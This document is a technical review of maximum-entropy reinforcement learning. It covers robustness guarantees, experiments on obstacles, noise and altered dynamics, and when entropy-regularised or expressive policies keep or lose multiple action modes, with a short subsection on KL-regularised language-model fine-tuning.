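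Adding policy entropy with the same coefficient leaves the set unchanged but weakens the bound, because it adds the term $\beta(\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\log A)$, which is never positive. Both bounds apply to the same policy, so the weaker one does not imply worse performance. Ashlag and colleagues accept this and note that policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy. With $n$ trajectories and $D$ state dimensions, the error of the usual nearest-neighbour estimator shrinks like $n^{-1/D}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for policy entropy. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories for policy entropy but 64 times as many for state entropy in six dimensions. Using too few trajectories can even reward a deterministic policy instead of a random one. If the agent measures state entropy on one trajectory at a time, it does best by always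 following the longest route to the goal, because that route visits the most states.

### Why entropy cannot replace a worst case over dynamics

For altered rewards, entropy reproduces the worst-case return exactly. For altered dynamics there are only lower bounds, and Ashlag and colleagues prove that no regulariser of this type can do better. Suppose that a regulariser $\Omega(\pi,P)$ depends only on the policy and the original dynamics $P$, and that for some set of altered dynamics

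$$\min_{\tilde P}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P,\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[r] + \Omega(\pi,P)$$

for every reward function. Now let the reward be a constant $c$ in every state. Changing the dynamics moves the agent between states that all pay the same, so the worst-case return is still $c$. The equation becomes $c = c+\Omega(\pi,P)$, and $\Omega$ must be zero for every policy and every $P$.

The argument works because the damage from altered dynamics depends on how much worse the other states are, and a regulariser that ignores the reward cannot account for this. Policy entropy, state entropy and their sum all ignore the reward, so none of them can match the worst-case return. The lower bounds are consistent with the theorem because they can be loose. An entropy-regularised policy might still be the most robust one in a particular task, since the theorem rules out only an exact match between the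 two objectives for all rewards.

Entropy regularisation can also seriously harm the performance of a risk-averse agent. Ashlag and colleagues measure risk by conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst few per cent of episodes. They prove that, for any entropy coefficient and any given amount, there is a task in which regularisation lowers this average by that amount.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option that always returns 10, or a gamble that returns −1000 one time in ten and 122.21 otherwise. The gamble averages 9.99, so an agent that maximises expected reward always takes the safe option. With $\beta=1$, an entropy-regularised agent takes the gamble almost half the time, because the two averages differ by only 0.01. About one episode in twenty then returns −1000, and the average over the worst 5% of episodes falls from 10 to about −995. This fall can be made as large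 as desired by increasing the gamble's possible loss and raising its possible gain to keep the average at 9.99.

Entropy regularisation can also make the loss less frequent. If the gamble averaged 10.01, the reward-maximising agent would take it every time, and the entropy-regularised agent would suffer the loss half as often. Neither objective depends on how widely returns vary, so the theorem shows that entropy gives no protection against this kind of risk, not that it usually increases it.

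### What an expressive policy adds

The reward guarantee depends on a policy's expected reward and entropy, not on its number of modes. A policy that spreads its actions evenly over one interval of width 0.4 has the same entropy, $\log 0.4$, as one that spreads them evenly over two separate intervals of width 0.2 each. If the two policies also earn the same expected reward, they have the same worst-case return, because the adversary sees each policy and cuts the rewards for the actions that policy takes.

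A richer policy class can therefore improve the guarantee only by reaching a higher value of the objective. In a single state, the possible gain is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the best simple policy to the Boltzmann policy. In the bandit with two correlated action components, the best Gaussian with independent components fell short of the optimum by about $0.83\beta$. A flow policy that learns the correlation raises the worst-case return by that amount, even though its distribution has a single peak. If a Gaussian matches the Boltzmann policy, a more flexible policy does not improve the guarantee. This supports Tang and Agrawal's view that the policy class can matter for robustness, but not the idea that robustness comes from having several modes.

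The same guarantee holds for implicit policies, even when their entropy can't be computed. A lower bound on the entropy gives a valid but smaller guaranteed return, so the bounds for semi-implicit and diffusion policies are useful. Substitutes for entropy, such as the distance between sampled actions, give no such guarantee. The guarantee also applies only if the agent keeps sampling its actions after training. Eysenbach and Levine observed in 2019 that many researchers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity, so it has no useful guarantee.

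Another result from the 2019 paper concerns an unknown goal instead of an adversary, and covering several options matters more there. The agent retries until it produces the target trajectory $\tau$, which has probability $p(\tau)$. An agent whose policy produces that trajectory with probability $\pi(\tau)$ needs $1/\pi(\tau)$ attempts on average. The best policy makes $\pi(\tau)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(\tau)}$, and it maximises the maximum-entropy objective for the reward $\tfrac12\log p(\tau)$.

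For example, suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. The best policy looks left 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. A policy that always looks left may never find the cookie. In continuous control, a policy with one narrow peak could fail in the same way if the possible goals were far apart. However, the result assumes that the agent forgets its earlier attempts. An agent that remembered them would look left, then right, and need 1.1 attempts on average.

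None of these theorems covers noisy observations, the disturbance that Tang and Agrawal tested in 2018. The theorems assume a fixed policy and a change in the rewards or dynamics, whereas observation noise changes how the agent acts in each true state. Counting the observation as part of the state would turn the noise into a change in dynamics, but the theorem still would not apply to an agent trained with perfect observations. The observation always equalled the true state during that training, so the original dynamics would lack the finite entropy that the theorem requires.

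## What experiments on robustness have found

Tang and Agrawal tested robustness to noisy observations by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every component of the observation in simulated locomotion tasks. They then trained a flow policy and a Gaussian policy on these tasks with PPO. Averaged over four seeds, the flow policy learned much faster on many tasks and performed better than the Gaussian policy on most of them. The Gaussian policy had usually performed better without noise, so the noise seems to have hurt it more. Part of the reversal could be due to differences in code, since the noise-free Gaussian results came from OpenAI's implementation.

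### Learning under noise

The noise was present throughout training, so the curves show how quickly each policy learned without ever seeing the exact state. They don't show whether a policy trained on clean observations would tolerate noise added later, which is what engineers usually want from a robust policy.

Entropy regularisation may have played no part in the result on the noisy locomotion tasks. Tang and Agrawal set $\beta=0$ on the ordinary versions, and they don't say whether they did the same on the noisy ones, which they discuss under the same heading. If they did, the experiment compares two policy classes without entropy regularisation and can't support their claim that combining entropy regularisation with a rich policy class produces robustness.

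Tang and Agrawal suggest that each task has several separate solutions and that noise blurs the boundaries between them. A Gaussian policy may then centre on a bad action between two good ones, while a flow policy can put a peak on each good action. They left investigating this explanation to future work. One could check it by sampling actions from the trained flow policy at fixed observations and counting the peaks in their distribution.

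Incomplete information can favour a policy with several peaks. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that when an agent can't observe the full state, the best random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. Suppose an agent without memory must steer through a door that is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and it can't see which. It gets through a door on the right with a steering command between 0.9 and 1.1, and a door on the left with one between −1.1 and −0.9. The door stays in place while the agent keeps trying. A deterministic policy repeats the same command, so it never gets through if the door is on the other side. A policy with narrow peaks at −1 and 1 eventually gets through either door, and usually needs fewer attempts than a policy with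 one broad peak centred at 0.

An agent that always steers right never succeeds if the door is on the left. One that chooses evenly between narrow peaks at 1 and −1 needs two attempts on average. The best Gaussian policy, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, needs about 21. However, the noise in the 2018 experiment changed at every step, so it would rarely have misled the agents for long. The example shows that the proposed explanation is possible but doesn't establish that it accounts for the learning curves.

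### Disturbances after training

Eysenbach and Levine trained agents in undisturbed environments and then changed the environments. Their main agent used soft actor-critic, whose policy is normally a squashed Gaussian with one peak in each state.

Eysenbach and Levine trained two agents, one with $\beta=0.01$ and the other with $\beta=0.00001$, on a pusher task in which a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. They then placed three 3 cm wide blocks between the puck and the goal and ran 100 episodes from the same starting state. The agent with more entropy often got round the blocks, while the other almost always hit them. The main text describes the second agent as TD3, a deterministic algorithm, but the appendix says that it used the same code as the first with a tiny $\beta$. If the appendix is right, little except entropy differed between the agents.

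An agent trained on the full maximum-entropy objective did not need an expressive policy to be robust to an obstacle. It could reach the goal by many routes because small random differences between actions add up over an episode. This result counts against part of the argument for implicit policies. Tang and Agrawal call an expressive policy a "necessary condition" for gaining the benefits of maximum-entropy learning from a simple entropy bonus.

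Maximum-entropy training has a different effect from adding noise to an ordinary policy. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine penalised the agent for entering certain regions near the start of its route. The maximum-entropy policy acted almost deterministically near these regions and more randomly after passing them. It often got round a new L-shaped obstacle in the second half of the route. A policy trained on reward alone always hit the obstacle. That policy could get past when independent Gaussian noise was added to its actions, but it then strayed into the penalised regions.

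In another task, a robot arm had to press a button that appeared to have moved. According to the appendix, the experimenters shifted the button's position only in the agent's observations. The maximum-entropy agent, with $\beta=10$, had learned to press the button from many different poses and coped better than an agent with almost no entropy. The test involved a steady error in the agent's observations, which none of the robustness theorems covers.

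Other tests varied the size of the disturbance. Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck a set distance in a random direction twenty steps into an episode of the pusher task. Agents trained with different entropy coefficients all did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with the larger displacements.

In a peg-insertion task, an optimisation algorithm searched for the hole position that hurt each policy most. The maximum-entropy policy and the ordinary one both succeeded almost every time when the hole could move only slightly. When it could move 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and at larger distances both failed.

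### Comparison with purpose-built methods

Eysenbach and Levine next changed the masses of simulated robots and compared soft actor-critic with two algorithms designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP. Both of these robust algorithms train an agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. Averaged over five seeds, soft actor-critic with a large entropy coefficient was at least competitive with both, although it is much simpler.

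The two competing methods were based on DDPG, an older algorithm, so soft actor-critic might have outperformed them for reasons other than entropy. To check this, Eysenbach and Levine tried giving them larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. The changes helped little, except that larger networks made PR-MDP the best method on Hopper when the robot was much heavier than in training. These checks make it less likely that network size or a second critic explains the result, but they don't isolate the effect of entropy.

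Their test of altered rewards is less informative. On four control tasks, they scored each policy on the worst reward in the theoretical robust set, which on average equals the policy's expected reward plus its entropy. Soft actor-critic was trained to maximise nearly the same quantity, with a weight of 0.2 on entropy instead of 1, so it should score well almost by definition. It beat an algorithm that trained directly against worst-case rewards, which suggests that entropy regularisation is an effective way to optimise this score. The test doesn't show that the agent would cope with the mistakes designers are likely to make when specifying a reward.

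### Noisy observations after training

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained agents on clean observations and added noise only in the tests. They used two chaotic systems: the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes instabilities such as those in a flame front. For each system, they trained ten Gaussian policies with PPO at each of five entropy levels, including zero. The entropy coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so every agent had the same objective for the rest.

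The robustness score was the relative increase in cost when noise was present. If noise raises a policy's cost from 100 to 130, for example, the score is 0.3. The experiments covered three noise levels and several starting regions. On both the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky systems, policies trained with entropy regularisation withstood noise better than those trained without it. Robustness kept improving on the Lorenz system as the initial entropy coefficient rose, but on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system it improved only up to an intermediate level and then got worse, particularly at the highest setting.

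A policy can look robust by this score because its cost is already high without noise. If noise raises a policy's cost from 200 to 240, the policy scores only 0.2, although it is worse than the one in the previous example both with and without noise. The scores therefore need to be read alongside the policies' costs on clean observations.

Every policy was a Gaussian, which has only one mode, so multi-modality can't explain the improvement. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues propose that entropy early in training leads to smoother policies. If a one-unit change in the observation can shift the average action by at most $L$, an observation error of 0.1 shifts it by at most $0.1L$, so the agent is less sensitive to noise when $L$ is small.

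The product of the sizes of the network's layers gives an upper limit on $L$. On the Lorenz system this product tended to fall as the entropy coefficient rose. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system it fell and then rose again, matching the pattern in the robustness results. The less robust policies also tended to be less smooth by a second measure, based on how sharply the action probabilities respond to changes in the network's parameters. These are correlations, and the study did not vary smoothness separately from entropy, but they offer a possible explanation for the robustness that requires neither an expressive policy nor randomness after training.

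In this study, the Gaussian's standard deviation was the same in every state, so an entropy bonus and the full maximum-entropy objective were equivalent for episodes of fixed length. This kind of robustness therefore does not require crediting actions for future entropy.

### Keeping a distance from failure

The experiments in *Viability of Future Actions* test a kind of robustness that depends on future entropy. The agents had to avoid certain states, and the experiments measured success by how often they did so, regardless of how much reward they earned.

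In a small grid world, an agent walks past a cliff it cannot enter. It has four moves in most squares but only three beside the cliff, so it can collect at most $\log3\approx1.10$ of entropy there instead of $\log4\approx1.39$. As $\beta$ rises, its most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal.

The researchers then trained soft actor-critic without action noise on two standard control tasks, with a large penalty for failure. In the tests, the agent took its most likely action at each step, and the researchers added uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to the motor command. The pendulum had to stay within 90° of upright, although it earned more reward by leaning towards a target at 40°. The hopper, a one-legged robot, earned reward for moving forward and had to stay in a healthy posture. The table gives the proportion of episodes without failure,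 averaged over 25 training runs.

| $\beta$ in training | Pendulum, $\epsilon=1$ | Pendulum, $\epsilon=2$ | Hopper, $\epsilon=0.5$ | Hopper, $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The largest disturbances were as strong as the largest command the agent could give, which was 2 for the pendulum and 1 for the hopper. More entropy in training clearly helped, though the trend was less regular for the hopper, whose results varied widely between runs. At $\beta=1$, the hopper agent failed in 11% of episodes even without noise.

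The agents earned less reward as they became safer. With more entropy, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and further from its target. The hopper moved more slowly, and in some runs with a high $\beta$ it learned to stand still. Standing still is safe and collects the reward for a healthy posture, but it doesn't do the intended task. The success rates in the table therefore overstate how useful these policies would be for a task that requires movement.

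A high $\beta$ can also make an agent less safe if the penalty for failure is too small. In one version of the grid world, the agent can fall off the cliff and stay there with all four moves still available. It then keeps collecting the maximum entropy bonus, so for any fixed penalty, a large enough $\beta$ makes falling attractive. In the pendulum and hopper tasks, failure ended the episode, so the agent stopped collecting the bonus. This acts as an extra penalty, but only if the policy's entropy is positive.

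Because the agent took its most likely action in the tests, its robustness came from where it had learned to go, not from random actions during testing. The researchers advise against reducing $\beta$ to zero during training if robustness matters. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues did reduce it to zero and still found a benefit, but for a different disturbance and probably for a different reason. A smooth policy can stay smooth after the entropy bonus ends, whereas an agent that keeps away from an edge only to collect the bonus no longer has an incentive to do so.

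### Two obstacle tests with different results

Ashlag and colleagues compared agents trained without entropy regularisation, with policy entropy, and with state entropy, which rewards visiting a wide range of states. The state-entropy agents also received some policy entropy to keep training stable. For each method, the researchers chose the largest coefficient that lowered ordinary performance by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents per method on an empty 8-by-8 grid with a goal in the opposite corner, and tested each one for 200 episodes after changing the grid:

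- When a long wall blocked part of the grid, state entropy did much better than policy entropy or no regularisation.
- When seven obstacles appeared at random positions, both kinds of entropy helped, and policy entropy did slightly better.
- When the goal moved to a random position, policy entropy helped, and state entropy helped considerably more.

These differences make sense if policy entropy mainly adds small deviations to one preferred route. Suppose an agent steps sideways 10% of the time. One such step gets it round a single blocked square, but if a wall requires five sideways steps in a row, the agent takes them only once in 100,000 attempts on average. An agent that already uses several routes can take one that avoids the wall.

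Ashlag and colleagues then repeated the pusher test with an obstacle in the puck's path, this time using PPO. The agent trained with policy entropy failed, while the one trained with state entropy often got round the obstacle. This seems to contradict Eysenbach and Levine, whose agent got round an obstacle in the same task using policy entropy alone.

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict. The displaced-puck test suggests that the agent needs a large entropy coefficient, and the 5% limit may have ruled one out. The algorithms also handle entropy differently. Soft actor-critic rewards future entropy and can be more random in some states than in others. PPO normally uses an entropy bonus, often with the same standard deviation in every state. If PPO was set up this way here, the agent had little reason to seek out parts of the task where it could vary its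 route without losing much reward.

The obstacles also differed in position and orientation. Both consisted of three blocks 3 cm wide, but the published coordinates place the two obstacles about 20 cm apart and at right angles to each other. A detour that was easy in one experiment may have been much harder in the other. Ashlag and colleagues also used a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. The two results are therefore compatible. Policy entropy can get an agent round an obstacle, but whether it does depends on the entropy coefficient, the algorithm and the obstacle's position. Running both algorithms on both obstacles over a range of entropy coefficients would show which of these matters most.

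Further tests by Ashlag and colleagues support the idea that visiting a variety of states helps an agent cope with large obstacles more than randomness in each action does. They trained an agent with both policy and state entropy, then for another two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy dropped sharply, but it coped with the obstacle about as well as before.

State entropy regularisation improved robustness less reliably when the agent estimated the entropy from few episodes. With only four episodes per estimate, it was no longer clearly more robust than policy entropy regularisation, although performance without the obstacle hardly changed. Increasing the weight on state entropy improved robustness at first, but further increases made little difference.

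### A missing comparison

Tang and Agrawal varied the policy class, probably without any entropy term, and trained with noise present. The later studies varied entropy and tested agents after training, but did not compare simple and expressive policy classes. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied policy class and entropy separately and then disturbed the trained agents. The claim that an expressive policy and an entropy bonus together produce robustness therefore remains largely untested.

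Researchers who work on expressive policies still cite robustness as a motive. Li and colleagues give robustness and exploration as their two reasons for including entropy in the objective. In *S²AC*, Messaoud, Mokeddem and colleagues (2024) mention robustness among the proposed benefits of expressive random policies, but their main results concern returns and how well the agent optimises the maximum-entropy objective.

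Dong and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment by varying both the policy class and the entropy in the critic, but their main comparisons measure returns on standard benchmarks. The displaced-puck test shows that agents with similar returns in an undisturbed environment can differ greatly once the environment changes.

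## When several modes appear and when they vanish

Tang and Agrawal suggest that their flow policy copes with noise because it can put a separate peak on each good action. But a policy that can represent several peaks may still end training with only one. Both the entropy bonus and the maximum-entropy objective pull the policy towards a Boltzmann policy, whose density is proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, so we can calculate how much probability each peak should receive.

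### How much probability each peak receives

Treat each peak of $Q$ as a plateau with value $Q_i$ and width $w_i$. Its share of the probability is proportional to $w_i\exp(Q_i/\beta)$, so the odds between two peaks satisfy

$$\log\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \log\frac{w_1}{w_2} + \frac{Q_1-Q_2}{\beta}.$$

Rounded peaks follow nearly the same rule when $\beta$ is small, with a width that depends on how sharply $Q$ falls away from the top.

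If two equally wide peaks have values of 10.0 and 9.9, the odds of choosing the higher one are about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 22,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$. The table gives the lower peak's share of the probability for different gaps in value.

| Gap in value | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

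The weaker of two equally wide peaks keeps at least a tenth of the probability only if the peaks' values differ by no more than $\beta\log9$, or about $2.2\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$ and values near 10, the two must be within about 0.2% of each other. Such close ties are rare in long tasks, because small differences in reward add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a route that earns 0.01 more at every step is worth 1 more in total.

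A wider peak can make up for a lower value. With eight action components, a peak twice as wide in every direction has 256 times the volume, which offsets a value gap of about $5.5\beta$.

Tests for multi-modality usually create exact ties by symmetry, for example by placing equally good goals around a central starting point. Even then, one option is better in most states. Suppose a ball lies a distance $x$ to the right of the midpoint between two goals, and going right is worth $2x$ more than going left. At $\beta=0.1$, the left-hand peak has at least a tenth of the probability only if $x$ is below 0.11. The Boltzmann policy therefore has two substantial peaks only in a narrow strip around the midpoint.

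A narrow strip helps the agent commit to one goal. If the ball's first step takes it 0.5 to the right, the gap in value grows to 1. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy then almost never turns back, but at $\beta=1$ it turns back 27% of the time. A coefficient large enough to keep both modes when their values are close but unequal can therefore make the agent switch back and forth between goals.

### Language-model training

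A similar rule applies to language models. Engineers who fine-tune them with reinforcement learning often penalise the KL divergence from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, instead of rewarding entropy. The optimal policy then gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and the odds between two answers satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

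*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) argues that a lack of variety is often the optimum of the objective, not a failure to optimise it. If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a correct answer that the original model gives a hundred times less often than another stays a hundred times rarer. If the rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, the better answer gets nearly all the probability.

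The paper's remedy changes the rewards of good answers to cancel the original model's preferences. It picks one good answer $y^*$ as an anchor and gives every answer above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(y^*) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

All these answers then have equal probability under the optimal policy. For an answer that was originally a hundred times less likely than the anchor, the correction at $\beta=0.1$ is only 0.46. The change improved diversity and quality in experiments with language models and models that generate molecules.

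### How an expressive policy loses a mode

Even when two peaks are exactly tied, a policy that could represent both may lose one. One cause is error in the critic. If the critic overestimates one of two actions worth 10 by just 1%, the odds of choosing it over the other become 22,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$. The agent can correct an overestimate because it keeps trying that action and observing the result, but it may never correct an underestimate because it stops trying the action.

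Poor exploration can have the same effect, because both the pathwise and the score-function gradients depend on the actions the agent has sampled. If these actions all lie on one side of a valley in $Q$, neither gradient contains information about a peak on the other side.

Missing a peak also lowers the objective only slightly. Maximising reward plus entropy in a state is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the Boltzmann policy. If the policy leaves out a peak with share $p$ and otherwise matches the Boltzmann policy, this divergence is only $-\log(1-p)$. The objective therefore falls by $0.69\beta$ when the policy drops one of two equal peaks, and by $1.39\beta$ when it drops three of four. At $\beta=0.01$ the second loss is 0.014, which is tiny compared with a value of 10. The return doesn't fall at all, because the remaining peak earns just as much reward.

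The entropy term restores a shrinking peak just as weakly. If a policy gives a share $q$ of its probability to a peak that should have half, the objective's slope with respect to $q$ is $\beta\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is about $\beta$ at $q=0.27$. Without an entropy term the slope is zero, so random differences between batches of experience can shift the shares until the agent no longer samples one of the peaks.

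This fits Tang and Agrawal's remark that positive entropy regularisation is "more likely to lead to multi-modality", though they don't report how often it did. A policy can also avoid collapse without an entropy bonus, as the flow policy of Shi and colleagues did when it took varied routes through a grid.

### Varied routes from a single peak

An agent with a Gaussian policy can reach different goals if its later actions amplify small differences between its early ones. This contradicts another of Tang and Agrawal's claims, that a unimodal policy can only commit an agent to one of several goals.

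Suppose a ball starts at position 0 between goals on the left and right, and each action moves it by $a = 0.5x + 0.1\varepsilon$, where $x$ is its position and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal. Each step multiplies the ball's position by 1.5 and adds a small random push, so early pushes are amplified the most. The first two account for about 80% of the variance in the ball's position after ten steps. By then it is typically about 5 units from the centre and equally likely to be on either side.

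### When a Gaussian averages and when it commits

A Gaussian policy that faces two good actions sometimes settles on one of them and sometimes on a useless action in between. The outcome depends partly on how wide the Gaussian is. Let $Q(a) = -(a^2-1)^2$, which has equal peaks of value 0 at $a=-1$ and $a=1$ and a valley of value −1 at $a=0$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the slope of the expected value with respect to the mean is

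$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[Q] = 4\mu\,(1-\mu^2-3v).$$

If $v$ is above 1/3 (a standard deviation above about 0.58), this slope always pushes the mean towards 0, so the policy averages the two peaks. A narrower Gaussian moves away from the centre and settles on one side.

The entropy term rewards the policy for staying wide. At $\beta=0.1$, the Gaussian can commit to one mode, with mean 0.98, standard deviation 0.11 and expected value −0.05, or average over the modes, with mean 0, standard deviation 0.60 and expected value −0.67. Committing gives the higher total of value and entropy when $\beta$ is below about 0.49. However, averaging remains a local optimum at every positive $\beta$, so a policy that starts out wide may never leave the centre. Above $\beta=2/3$, averaging is the only stable outcome.

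Neighbouring states also matter, because a standard policy network's mean action changes continuously with the state. If the best action is to go right on one side of a boundary and left on the other, the mean has to pass through every action in between, however narrow the Gaussian is. Similarly, in two dimensions, if the mean action points outwards everywhere on a ring of states, it must be zero at some state inside the ring. But if the same action is good in every state, the network can output it everywhere.

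In imitation learning, the training method also affects whether a Gaussian policy averages the modes or captures just one. Maximum likelihood gives the Gaussian the same mean and variance as the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrations use −1 and half use 1, the Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is centred between the two modes. Tang and Agrawal note that adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's output from the demonstrations, tends to capture individual modes, so a Gaussian trained that way may settle on one of them.

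### Tasks with several equal goals

Tang and Agrawal tested multi-modality in several ways. The optimal policy for their Gaussian bandit, which they list under multi-modality, has a single peak, so the bandit instead tests whether a policy can learn correlated actions.

Tang and Agrawal's four-goal task tests multi-modality. A ball starts at a random point near the origin, the agent pushes it with a two-dimensional force, and the reward depends on the distance to the nearest goal. The trained blackbox policy sent the ball to several goals. Tang and Agrawal also plotted sampled actions at three states and found that the number of modes varied by state, as expected of a Boltzmann policy when only some states have several actions tied for best.

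In a harder task, an arm had to reach either of two targets by applying torques to two joints. The flow policy reached both targets, while the Gaussian policy always went to the same one. The evidence is a set of plotted trajectories, which doesn't establish that the flow policy had two peaks in any one state.

For the multi-modal tasks, Tang and Agrawal used entropy coefficients of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. At 0.001, the lower of two equally wide peaks keeps at least a tenth of the probability only if its value is within about 0.002 of the other's. These experiments therefore suggest that an expressive policy can preserve several modes when symmetry gives them equal value, but they provide little evidence about tasks where one solution is slightly better.

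Dong and colleagues used a similar four-goal task to test MaxEntDP. The reward penalised speed and distance from the nearest goal. Trajectories plotted after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 training steps show the agent learning to reach all four goals. They do not report how often the agent chose each goal or compare it with a Gaussian agent on this task.

Liu and colleagues compared a Gaussian policy with their diffusion policy on a multi-goal task, at three points where different goals were equally attractive. The diffusion policy's actions formed more than one cluster at these points. The Gaussian policy averaged actions towards opposite goals and barely moved. Starting from the origin, it earned −41.80, compared with −11.94 for the diffusion policy. From the other two points, it earned −16.47 and −6.47, while the diffusion policy earned 1.82 and 1.49.

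Here several modes clearly helped the agent earn more reward, but Liu and colleagues caution that the advantage shrinks when the best policy has only one mode. The result is also surprising because their entropy bonus covers only the final noise and does not directly reward a second peak. The second peak may have come from what the agent learned in neighbouring states. If an agent learns to go right from one side of a balance point and left from the other, a flexible network may produce a peak for each direction at the point itself, whereas a Gaussian averages the two directions.

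### Separating entropy from the policy class

Sanokowski and colleagues designed a task in which neighbouring states cannot supply a missing mode. The agent faces one of eight directions, and in every state it earns the most by turning 45° either left or right. They plotted the complete action distribution of each trained policy in each state:

- A Gaussian policy trained with entropy by REPPO chose only one of the two turns in every state.
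- DPPO, a diffusion policy without an entropy term, also had only one mode in each state.
- Diffusion policies trained with entropy by PPO, REPPO and WPO put probability on both turns.

Comparing DPPO with the diffusion version of PPO is especially useful because both treat the denoising steps in the same way but differ in the entropy term. On this task, neither entropy nor an expressive policy was enough alone, as expected from Tang and Agrawal's argument. The agents also optimised future entropy, but this probably made little difference. Every state offers the same two turns, so the agent cannot gain entropy by moving to a different state, and a plain entropy bonus would have the same optimum.

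Sanokowski and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each policy's distribution over action sequences and the ideal one. It was 3.7 nats for the diffusion version of REPPO and 927 nats for the Gaussian version. The diffusion policy learned both modes even though the bound it optimised was loose by a further 285 nats.

The Gaussian policy settled on one turn here but averaged between goals in the multi-goal task of Liu and colleagues. The continuity of the network's output can explain the difference. In the turning task, the network can output the same turn everywhere, whereas in the multi-goal task the best direction changes from one side of the balance point to the other. The two-target arm fits this account if it always starts from the same position, because the network can then move it towards one target without learning to switch.

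### Several modes in manipulation

Robot manipulation is a more realistic test because random starting positions usually break exact ties. Sanokowski and colleagues trained a robot to stack two cubes in either order. For each starting position, they multiplied the entropy of the stacking order among successful attempts by the success rate, giving a score from 0 to 1 bit. The diffusion policies averaged between 0.149 and 0.170 bits, and the Gaussian policy averaged 0.072.

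The score mixes success with diversity, so a policy can raise it by failing less often. The diffusion policies succeeded more often than the Gaussian, so their advantage in diversity alone is probably smaller than their advantage in score. All these scores are also low. If a policy always succeeded, a score of 0.17 bits could mean that it used both orders equally often from about one starting position in six and only one order from the rest. A Boltzmann policy would behave in much the same way if one order were usually a little easier.

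How the policy draws its actions also affected the result. The diffusion version of REPPO scored 0.096 when its initial noise was random but its later denoising steps were deterministic. The score rose to 0.188, with a success rate of 88.9%, when the policy generated four actions at a time. Choosing several actions together may make the robot less likely to switch plans halfway.

On Push-T, the diffusion policy's preferred direction of rotation reversed when Sanokowski and colleagues moved the block's starting angle from 190° to 192°. At 190° the policy scored 0.467 bits, which, given its near-perfect success rate there, corresponds to a split of about nine to one between the two directions. A reversal within two degrees is consistent with the narrow strip of near-ties in the Boltzmann calculation, but the result comes from a single training run.

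The Gaussian scored only 0.012 bits at the same angle, mainly because it rarely succeeded. Its success rate was at most 1.4%, which limited its score to 0.014 bits, so its few successes must have been divided fairly evenly between the directions. One would expect frequent failure if its mean action was passing through the useless range between two good ones.

### Collapse despite balanced demonstrations

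Imitation learning avoids two difficulties of reinforcement learning. The demonstrations already contain the modes, so the network doesn't have to discover them, and there is no critic that could estimate their values incorrectly.

Tang and Agrawal used imitation to combine behaviours that would be hard to learn together. In a simple example, an agent moves along a line from −10 to 10, and an expert heads for one end at random. Tang and Agrawal trained a blackbox policy on 10,000 of the expert's trajectories. Like the expert's, its action distribution had two peaks over much of the line and increasingly one peak near the ends. In a second example, they trained one simulated swimmer to move forwards and another to move backwards. A flow policy and a blackbox policy each learned both behaviours from the combined trajectories.

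More recent results are less encouraging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained diffusion policies to imitate demonstrations of Push-T with the block starting 180° from its target, which made clockwise and anticlockwise rotation equally good. They paired every demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image, so the two directions were exactly balanced.

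All ten training runs nevertheless produced a policy that strongly favoured one direction. The favoured direction varied between runs, which rules out a built-in preference for one side. On average, a policy took its favoured direction in 97.6% of its 50 attempts. Eight policies never took the other direction, and the remaining two took it about 12% of the time on average.

Pan and colleagues also found no clear modes on this task and attributed this to a shortage of conflicting demonstrations. Here the mirrored demonstrations guaranteed a conflict, but the policies still lost one of the modes.

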